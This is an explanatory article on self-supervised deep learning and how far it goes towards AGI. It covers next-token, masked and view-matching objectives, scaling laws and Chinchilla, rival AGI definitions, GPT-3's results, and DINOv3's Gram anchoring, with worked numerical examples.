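# Unsupervised Deep Learning and the Distance to Artificial General Intelligence

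## What unsupervised deep learning is and what "general intelligence" would mean

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a neural network learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The network consists of layers of simple numerical operations, whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. The parameters start at random values. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error.

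Unsupervised deep learning trains neural networks on data without human-supplied answers. The network receives raw text, images, sound, video or biological sequences, predicts some parts of the data from others, and learns from its errors. Most researchers now call this self-supervised learning. Every large language model starts with this kind of training, and these models can now do so many different things that the method has become central to an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. How far away AGI is depends partly on what the method can do and partly on the definition of AGI.

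Supervised learning is learning from labels. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) uses the example of naming an animal species from a picture. The network trains on photographs that people have labeled with the correct species name, and it succeeds if it can name the species in new photographs.

The same photographs can train a network without the names. A square in the middle of a zebra is covered, the network fills it in from the rest of the picture, and its guess is compared with the original. To do this well, the network has to learn that stripes continue and that legs join bodies, though it is never given the word "zebra". A photograph also provides far more to learn from than its label. The label is one word, while a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds about 150,000 numbers, any of which can serve as a target.

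Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. Suppose a language model has to work out 17 × 24, and a small program awards one point for 408 and nothing for any other answer. The model tries the problem many times, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable, without anyone showing it those steps. A single score for a whole attempt gives little information, so it helps to start from a network that already gets the answer right occasionally.

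### Three self-supervised objectives

**Predicting the next token.** A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, often a word or part of one. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, point out that the idea stretches well beyond text: a token can be a patch of an image, a short slice of audio or a burst of activity in a nerve cell. The model reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training then compares this forecast with the token that really came next and adjusts the parameters so that this token would have got a higher probability. This happens at every position in the text. The loss is the average over all T positions:

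Loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | tokens before t)

Take the three-token sentence "Cats chase mice", and suppose a model gives these probabilities (the logarithms are natural ones):

| Token | What the model has read | Probability it gave | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | nothing yet | 0.125 | 2.08 |
| chase | Cats | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| mice | Cats chase | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 4.16, and dividing by three gives the loss, 1.39. Raising e to the power 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given "mice" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 1.19 and the perplexity 3.3. The three probabilities multiply to 1/64, the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, so lowering the loss is the same as making the real text more probable. This is the classical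 aim of unsupervised learning, which Favero defines as fitting a probability distribution to the data. Researchers have found that this loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as models, data and computing power grow.

A model can also learn by filling in hidden parts of its input. Given "Cats ___ mice", it has to supply the verb. The arithmetic is almost the same as in next-token prediction. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes the difference as one of context, with a next-token model conditioning on the tokens before the target and a masked model conditioning on every uncovered token on both sides. The practical difference is large, because a next-token model can write by adding its own prediction to the text and continuing from there. A masked model such as Google's BERT is better suited to turning existing text into internal representations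 that other programs then use. The method also works on images, where the network fills in missing patches and the error can be the difference in pixel values.

**Matching two views.** In this family the network never has to reproduce the data at all. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, describe a method called BYOL, which goes like this:

1. Take one photograph and make two altered copies, each with its own random crop and shifted colours.
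2. Pass one copy through an "online" network and the other through a "target" network of the same design. Each produces a list of numbers, a representation of the picture.
3. Have a small extra network, the predictor, guess the target's list from the online list.
4. Scale both lists to length one and take the squared distance between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 4 if they point in opposite directions.
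5. Adjust the online network and its predictor to shrink that distance, then move the target network's parameters a tiny step (at most 0.4% of the way) towards the online network's.

Researchers hope the network keeps what the two copies share, such as the fact that there is a zebra in them, and drops what differs, such as the lighting. But the network can also reach the lowest possible loss without learning anything, by giving the same list of numbers for a zebra, a teapot and everything else, because the two copies then agree perfectly. Researchers call this collapse. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that collapse still minimizes the loss even if the network must also predict the representations of hidden patches. A constant output makes the matching error zero, and a predictor that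 always returns the same constant makes the prediction error zero. Neither error can be negative, so no other solution does better.

Other kinds of training do not have this problem. As *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) explains, a network trained with labels has to keep the zebra and the teapot apart because their labels differ, and a network that must rebuild its input cannot do so from a constant representation. Next-token prediction also avoids the problem, because a model that made the same prediction in every context would have a high loss.

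So matching methods need a safeguard. Contrastive methods also train on pairs of different pictures, pushing their representations apart. BYOL has no such pairs, and Grill and colleagues reported that it did not collapse in their experiments, for reasons they could only conjecture. In one test, an untrained network with random parameters gave only 1.4% accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A second network, trained only to predict the first one's outputs, reached 18.8%, and the full method reached 74.3%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues later showed that if the online network settles, the slowly moving target settles at the same point, so the target alone cannot rule out collapse. They favour an explicit penalty for outputs that bunch together. In LeJEPA, Balestriero and LeCun go further and push the outputs towards a cloud spread equally in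 every direction.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) combines hiding and matching. The network predicts a representation of the missing part instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

### From raw data to a working system

Self-supervised learning is usually the first of three training stages, called pretraining. Developers train a model on one of these objectives, using a very large body of raw data. For language, this produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If the text is "What is the capital of France?", the model may well continue with another quiz question, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

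Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Serre and Pavlick describe the usual order, in which developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers that people wrote) and then use reinforcement learning to adjust its answers to match human preferences. Since 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach models long chains of reasoning. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is a little blurry. Fine-tuning on demonstrations typically uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on text written for the purpose. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already shows some of the time, so a skill that appears after post-training may depend a good deal on pretraining.

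When a trained model is used, its parameters normally stay fixed, and whatever it picks up from a conversation lasts only as long as the text remains in its input. It can still learn from that text, and a large model shown a few worked examples in a prompt can often do the next one. Image networks are used differently. Grill and colleagues got their 74.3% by freezing the pretrained network and training one simple classifier on its outputs, which is known as using frozen features.

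Training without labels has gone in and out of fashion. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto found a way to train networks with many layers, which gradient descent had usually handled badly. They first trained each layer in turn, without labels, to model the activity of the layer below, and then tuned the whole network. The unlabelled stage gave the parameters a good starting point, and the method helped revive interest in deep networks. Its advantage shrank once labelled data and fast graphics chips became widely available. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin with a network that started from random values and learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Labelled training then dominated for several years. It suited language less well, because labelled text is scarce and raw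 text is plentiful. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design in which each token's representation draws on weighted links to other tokens. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT combined it with pretraining on unlabelled text.

### Rival meanings of general intelligence

Loss has an agreed formula. AGI does not, and the three definitions that matter most here measure different things.

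The economic definition comes from OpenAI, whose charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the charter to 2018 and reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. The definition is useful because such systems would have visible effects on hiring and wages. It doesn't specify how a system must acquire its abilities. It is also hard to apply. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or pay, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

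A psychological definition is easier to test. For Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, AGI is an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow a standard theory of human cognition and split general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a score:

- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, and retrieving them
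- seeing, hearing, and speed

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100% on tests that resemble those psychologists give to people and leave out physical skill. They specify human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI, so a high score is not a forecast of automation.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He rejects skill itself as the measure because, he argues, developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can give a program as much skill as they like at any task. We can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, since the person must have used general abilities to learn the game, but a chess program's skill may have come from its developers. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark Chollet designed, follows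 this approach in *ARC-AGI Series*, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

Imagine a system called Factotum. Its makers pretrained it on most of the text and video in existence, then post-trained it on millions of practice tasks for each of 300 occupations. With nobody supervising it, it does better work than people in jobs that make up 70% of all wages. On the economic definition, if "most" is measured by pay, Factotum is AGI. But its parameters are fixed, and it retains nothing from one day to the next. Storing long-term memories is one of the ten abilities in the psychological definition, so even with full marks on the other nine, Factotum would score 90% and fall short. Rereading a notebook every morning would help it at work, but wouldn't give it the underlying ability that Hendrycks and colleagues want to test. Then a new occupation appears, repairing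 a kind of machine that did not exist before. A person becomes competent in two weeks, but Factotum needs another million practice tasks, so it falls far short of ARC Prize's definition. Its makers can supply those tasks and raise its share of wages, but this won't make it learn more efficiently.

The results are reversed for an ordinary well-educated adult, who meets the psychological and learning definitions more or less by construction but fails the economic one, because no one outperforms other people in most kinds of paid work.

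The same problem arises with real systems. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) had already assessed, under rival families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychological and learning definitions, and the economic ones gave no verdict for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the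 scoring, so the paper better supports the point that verdicts depend on the definition than any verdict on today's models.

Goldfeder and colleagues, among them Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, would drop the term. They argue that humans are specialists, good at what evolution made important and poor at much else, and that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those. Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Their preference for measuring how fast a system learns new tasks doesn't depend on that word, and it puts them close to Chollet. They regard self-supervised learning as a promising way to acquire the background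 knowledge that fast learning needs.

Definitions of general intelligence also differ in how they treat pretraining. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the large language models of several years ago. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas considers next-word prediction a special task, because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a model that has mastered it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. On this view generality is separate from skill, so the early language models were general even though they were not very good, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The AI researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet first. The economic definition ignores how much a system has read because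 it considers only results, whereas Chollet's treats that reading as experience, which counts against the system. A defender of pretraining can fairly answer that people also start with a great deal from evolution and childhood, and that it is unclear how much of a model's reading should count against it. ARC Prize avoids this difficulty by building its tests only on knowledge that people have at birth or pick up very early in life.

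## GPT-3 and the claim that scale is enough

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, did much to popularize the idea that next-word prediction can lead to general ability. Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples to do a new task. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks with a few examples in its prompt, and OpenAI achieved this mainly by making an existing design much bigger. Many people concluded that even bigger models would eventually produce AGI.

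### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier model. Most of its training text came from a filtered archive of web pages, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

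The training compute follows from these two numbers. For each token, the network uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³, using the exact parameter count.

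The researchers then froze GPT-3's parameters and tested it in several ways. In the "zero-shot" tests, the prompt contained only an instruction. In the "few-shot" tests, it also contained as many worked examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with them. The best earlier system, which was trained for the task and could search 21 million documents, scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples, compared with a previous best of 68.0%, partly because the examples showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. GPT-3 also solved every two-digit addition in the test and 80.2% of the three-digit ones.

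A filtering bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, so Brown and colleagues rescored the model on only the questions that did not overlap with that data. Most scores barely changed, and the LAMBADA score changed by less than half a point. The model's failures are harder to dismiss. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards.

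It is unclear how much of this was learning. A model that translates after reading three examples must have picked up French during pretraining, and the examples only specify the task. Invented puzzles are a better test. In one, Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time without examples and 67% of the time with 100 of them, so it probably learned something from the prompt. By Chollet's standard, GPT-3 was still an inefficient learner, because it had read far more text than any person reads in a lifetime.

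### How loss falls with scale

OpenAI had reasons to expect a bigger model to be better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law. Multiplying the model's size, its data or its training compute by a fixed factor cut the loss by a fixed percentage, provided that neither of the other two was limiting the model's performance.

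| What grows | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute, divided optimally between the two | 0.050 | 11% |

The last row matters most to a developer with a budget. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, which is 0.89. A model with a loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, and its perplexity would fall from 7.4 to 5.9. Another tenfold increase would take the loss to 1.59. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million times. Progress is therefore steady but expensive, and whether it is worth paying for depends on what the lower loss makes possible.

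GPT-3 extended the compute trend by a factor of a hundred, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from it. Nobody has fully explained why the law holds. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the question as open for the kind of loss language models use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits and adds a floor below which the loss cannot go. This floor must exist because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable.

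Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to spend extra compute. Their fits implied that ten times the compute should go into a model more than five times as large, with less than twice as much text. GPT-3 and its immediate successors were accordingly very large and read relatively little. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

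Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the minimum loss. The second term is the loss added by a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite training. A fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model shrinks the second term and raises the third. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find the best balance, and with all three, model size and data grew at about the same rate, so a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both.

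Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of how they measured short training runs. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model's weights towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues gave all their models the same long schedule and recorded the loss along the way, so their loss figures for short runs were too high. Most of their models were also very small.

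Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one comparison at large scale, but Chinchilla beat Gopher by a wide margin with no extra compute, which counts against the view that compute is all that matters.

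Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which became the rule of thumb, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. By that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimizes only the training loss for a given training budget. A smaller model also takes less compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who expects a 30-billion-parameter model to process ten trillion tokens in use could save 28% of the total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data instead. Developers have trained models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama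 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. This heavy use of data is one reason why people began to worry about the supply of text.

### Why prediction might produce general ability

A falling loss matters for AGI only if it brings more general ability. The usual argument that it does starts from what good prediction requires. A model could memorise the answer to "48 plus 76", but there are a million possible sums of two numbers below 1,000, and most of them appear rarely or never in text. A model can predict them all only by adding. Text also records chess games, chemical reactions and quarrels between relatives, so on this argument a model that predicted all of it well would have to model whatever produced it.

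For addition, this seems to be roughly what happened. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. They searched for only two ways of writing each sum, so they may have missed some, but memorised answers are unlikely to explain a score of 80%. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

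However, the loss only weakly rewards learning things that are difficult and rare. On a page of 1,000 tokens, one might be the answer to a hard problem. If a model learns to solve the problem and raises its probability for that token from 0.01 to 0.9, the average loss on the page falls by 0.0045. Another model could get the same reduction without solving the problem, by raising its probability for every correct token by less than half a percent of its value. Brown and colleagues criticized their own method for weighting every token equally. They also noted that a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict, and that GPT-3 had no experience of the physical world. Although their paper persuaded many others that scale was enough, these OpenAI researchers concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement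 learning and images.

A second strand of the argument treats prediction as compression, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) gives the modern version, which uses a technique called arithmetic coding. Take "Cats chase mice" again, with probabilities of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 for the three tokens:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and give every possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. Keep the slice for "Cats", which is 1/8 wide.
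2. Divide that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way and keep the quarter that belongs to "chase", which leaves 1/32.
3. Keep the half that belongs to "mice", which leaves 1/64.
4. Store any number inside this final slice. That takes about six binary digits, and anyone with the same model can reverse the steps to recover the sentence.

The total loss on this sentence was 4.16 nats, or six bits. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses text into a smaller file. The loss matches the compressed file size closely enough that researchers don't need to build the compressor, and *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) estimates compression rates for sound recordings from the loss alone.

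Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used compression to explain why unsupervised learning works in a 2023 talk, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports. Supervised learning has a mathematical guarantee that a network that does well on enough examples will probably do well on new ones from the same source. Learning from raw text has no such guarantee, because predicting text is not the task anyone ultimately cares about. Sutskever imagines compressing the raw text together with the answers to that task. A good compressor uses whatever the two have in common, so the joint file is smaller than two separate files would be. The saving measures how much the text helps with the task. The ideal compressor would be the shortest program that outputs the data, which nobody can compute, but training a large network can be seen as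 a rough search for it.

The link between compression and general ability is much less certain than the equivalence between loss and file size, because it depends on what the ideal compressor would find, and gradient descent may find something else. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts an audience member's point during the talk that the order of the data makes no difference to the shortest program but does affect what a network learns. A real compressor can also do well on common patterns but miss the rare ones that a hard task needs. The empirical evidence is more encouraging. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models' average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as their compression of text improves.

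### Whether skills follow the loss

Individual skills have often seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which averages can hide. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 experiment, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of the two-digit additions and less than 10% of the three-digit ones right, far below GPT-3's scores. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that large models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones.

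Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.5, and that this rises smoothly with scale to 0.8 and then 0.95. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The jump is real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, but someone tracking accuracy per digit could have predicted it. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some skills become predictable only once the loss has fallen below a threshold. If so, it would be hard to foresee them from smaller models.

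Better scoring doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five families of models. They first measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, among everything it could have written next. On a test of school science, this probability rose closely with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured it among only the answer choices, as the test itself does, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

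A model's loss on the right answers can improve without its multiple-choice score improving. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, so it chooses correctly. A larger model has learned that both are sensible things to write and gives them 0.06 and 0.08. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it chooses the wrong one. To forecast the score, researchers would also need to know how the probabilities of tempting wrong answers change with scale, which the loss on the right answers doesn't measure.

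More recent results on forecasting are more encouraging, but they don't establish the strong claim about scale. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained 130 models at Apple and fitted a power law directly from training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on twelve benchmarks, without first predicting the loss. They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used for the fit. The average error was two percentage points, though it was 5.6 points for school mathematics problems. This is useful for planning a training run, but even the biggest of these models used only about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. The fit also left out runs that scored within five points of random guessing, so it forecasts how a skill improves once a model has begun to show it, but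 not when a new one will appear, which was the question in the emergence dispute.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can perform after post-training, given its pretraining compute. They gathered scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, this score rose with compute and did not change over time, so a curve fitted to older models also worked for newer ones. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's total, it was 56% on a hard test of academic knowledge. Compute seems to set the limit on that test, and base models already score close to it.

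On the hardest competition-style mathematics problems, by contrast, the ceiling was 54% at 10²⁴ operations but kept rising from one period to the next without any increase in compute. Base models scored far below this ceiling, and well below the ceiling for following instructions. Zhang and colleagues can't isolate the cause because they compared models built by many different groups, but better post-training is the obvious candidate. Pretraining on more text may therefore reliably give a model more knowledge, while reasoning depends much more on post-training.

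### The claim in 2026

Researchers' views on this claim have changed since 2020. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that scaling up the pretraining of a transformer will not be sufficient for AGI, which they define as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They describe a fairly broad consensus that today's methods, which add post-training and long reasoning, are insufficient too. The missing abilities include learning continually after training and making reliable decisions in changing situations. They think developers may be able to add these to existing systems without replacing the basic approach, though they don't rule out a more fundamental obstacle. Post-training has also begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more, so "scaling" no longer refers mainly to pretraining, as it did for GPT-3.

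Genewein and colleagues do keep the compression argument. They see pretraining as a limited approximation of a universal compressor, and they connect it to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly. AIXI is impossible to build, but recent theoretical work suggests that its performance could depend mostly on its predictor. This is some reason to think that a sufficiently good predictor, combined with planning, could be very capable. Genewein and colleagues call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, which seems right, because a theorem about an ideal agent doesn't establish how close a trained transformer comes to it.

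Their strongest case for scale concerns what happens after AGI. They estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective compute by about ten each year. If somebody built a system as capable as one person, that growth would soon allow millions of fast copies to run at once, and they find it hard to believe that this would fall short of superintelligence. They may well be right, but they take the first human-level system for granted.

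Genewein and colleagues discuss an obstacle that bears directly on the idea that predicting text means modelling what produced it. People produced the text, so a model may learn their concepts without learning how to invent new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, calls this the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a modern model trained on just as many tokens, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model would work its way to general relativity. I suspect most readers will share this intuition, but the thought experiment is not a clean test of prediction, because physicists could do experiments and the model could only read. A person who had only the same texts might not arrive at general relativity either.

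## Images and speech: DINOv3 and Omnilingual ASR

Text is unusually well suited to self-supervised learning because people have already divided it into words, which name things they care about. A photograph or sound recording is a long series of measurements without such divisions. GPT-3's wide range of abilities could therefore come from the training method, the text, or both. Two systems that Meta released in 2025 help separate these explanations because they apply self-supervised learning to images and speech. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion unlabeled, uncaptioned images. Omnilingual ASR (automatic speech recognition) began by training on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech.

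### How DINOv3 learns

"DINO" is short for self-distillation with no labels. Distillation means training one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student, like BYOL's target network. Meta's researchers published the first DINO in 2021 and DINOv2, which had 1.1 billion parameters, in 2023. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network with 6.7 billion. One training step goes like this:

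1. Cut ten crops from a photograph, two large and eight small. Give the teacher only the large ones and the student all ten.
2. Have each network produce one list of numbers for the whole crop and another for every patch of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. Turn the whole-crop list into probabilities over roughly 256,000 categories. Nobody defines these categories, which take shape during training.
4. Adjust the student so that its probabilities for one crop match the teacher's for a different crop of the same photograph. A crop that shows only a zebra's ear should end up in the same category as the whole zebra.
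5. Hide some patches from the student and adjust it to match the teacher's output for those as well.
6. Move the teacher's parameters a small step towards the student's.

DINOv3 avoids collapse, which here would mean putting every photograph into one category, mainly by balancing the teacher's probabilities. An algorithm called Sinkhorn-Knopp rescales them so that every category gets the same total across a batch of photographs. With four photographs and four categories, for example, if the teacher gives every photograph the same probabilities, rescaling changes them to 25% for each category, and the student's loss can't fall below ln 4, or 1.39. If each photograph has its own category, the loss can fall almost to zero, so the student can reach a lower loss by telling photographs apart. Siméoni and colleagues also add a penalty for placing the representations of different photographs close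 together, which is the kind of safeguard Giakoumoglou and colleagues recommended.

The loss used no labels, but human choices shaped the data. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to group similar images and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1.689 billion. They then added images that resembled those in standard research collections, along with some of the collections themselves, and drew one batch in ten from ImageNet alone. In a shorter test run, a network trained on this mixture identified plant and animal species with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the unsorted images.

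### Why long training spoiled the fine detail

As Siméoni and colleagues trained their largest network, its accuracy at naming ImageNet objects kept rising, but its segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 of the million training steps and ended below its early level. Segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or sky, needs accurate information about each patch of an image, while classification needs only a summary of the image.

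Early in training, a patch's representation resembled those of other patches of the same object. By 600,000 steps it also resembled those of many unrelated patches, and all the patch representations had become more like the summary of the whole image. The whole-image objective had come to dominate the patch objective. This problem mainly affects networks with more than about 300 million parameters, so it threatened the plan to improve image models by making them bigger. Researchers had seen a milder form of it in DINOv2.

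Siméoni and colleagues' remedy, Gram anchoring, holds on to the pattern of similarities among patches from an earlier point in training. A Gram matrix is a table of the similarity between every pair of patches, where 1 means that their two lists of numbers point the same way. Let X be the patch representations, one row per patch, each scaled to length one. The extra loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables:

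Gram loss = ‖X(now) X(now)ᵀ − X(early) X(early)ᵀ‖²

Take three patches, on a zebra's back, on its leg and on the sky behind it, with these invented similarities:

| Pair of patches | Early network | Current network | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| back and leg | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| back and sky | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| leg and sky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

The last column adds up to 0.42, and the matrix contains each pair twice, so the loss is 0.84. Most of it comes from the zebra's list of numbers becoming more similar to the sky's. If training rotated all three lists together, the similarities and the loss would stay the same, so the network can change its representations as long as it keeps the similarities between them.

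Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20k, a collection of labelled scenes, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the early network processed the images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Anchoring to a network from step one million worked worse because its patch features had already drifted.

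Other groups have since adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), a model for images of cancer tissue, includes a Gram stage in its training. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the benefits depend on the size of the network and on which earlier network supplies the similarities.

This episode complicates the case for scale. In language models, more pretraining has mostly gone along with better average scores, but here more training on the same objective degraded a useful ability, and the researchers had to change the objective to restore it.

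### What the frozen features can do

Siméoni and colleagues froze the network and trained at most one linear layer on its outputs for each test below. They compared it with DINOv2 and two leading models trained on image-caption pairs, Meta's Perception Encoder and Google's SigLIP 2. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over 150 categories.

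| Test | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 55.9 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 42.7 |
| Depth error indoors, in metres (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Matching points on an object across views | 64.4% | 60.1% | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Identifying species, iNaturalist 2021 | 89.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| Naming objects, ImageNet | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% |

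DINOv3 leads by a wide margin on tasks that depend on location or shape. The caption-trained models keep a small lead at naming objects, which had long been the strong point of training with labels or captions.

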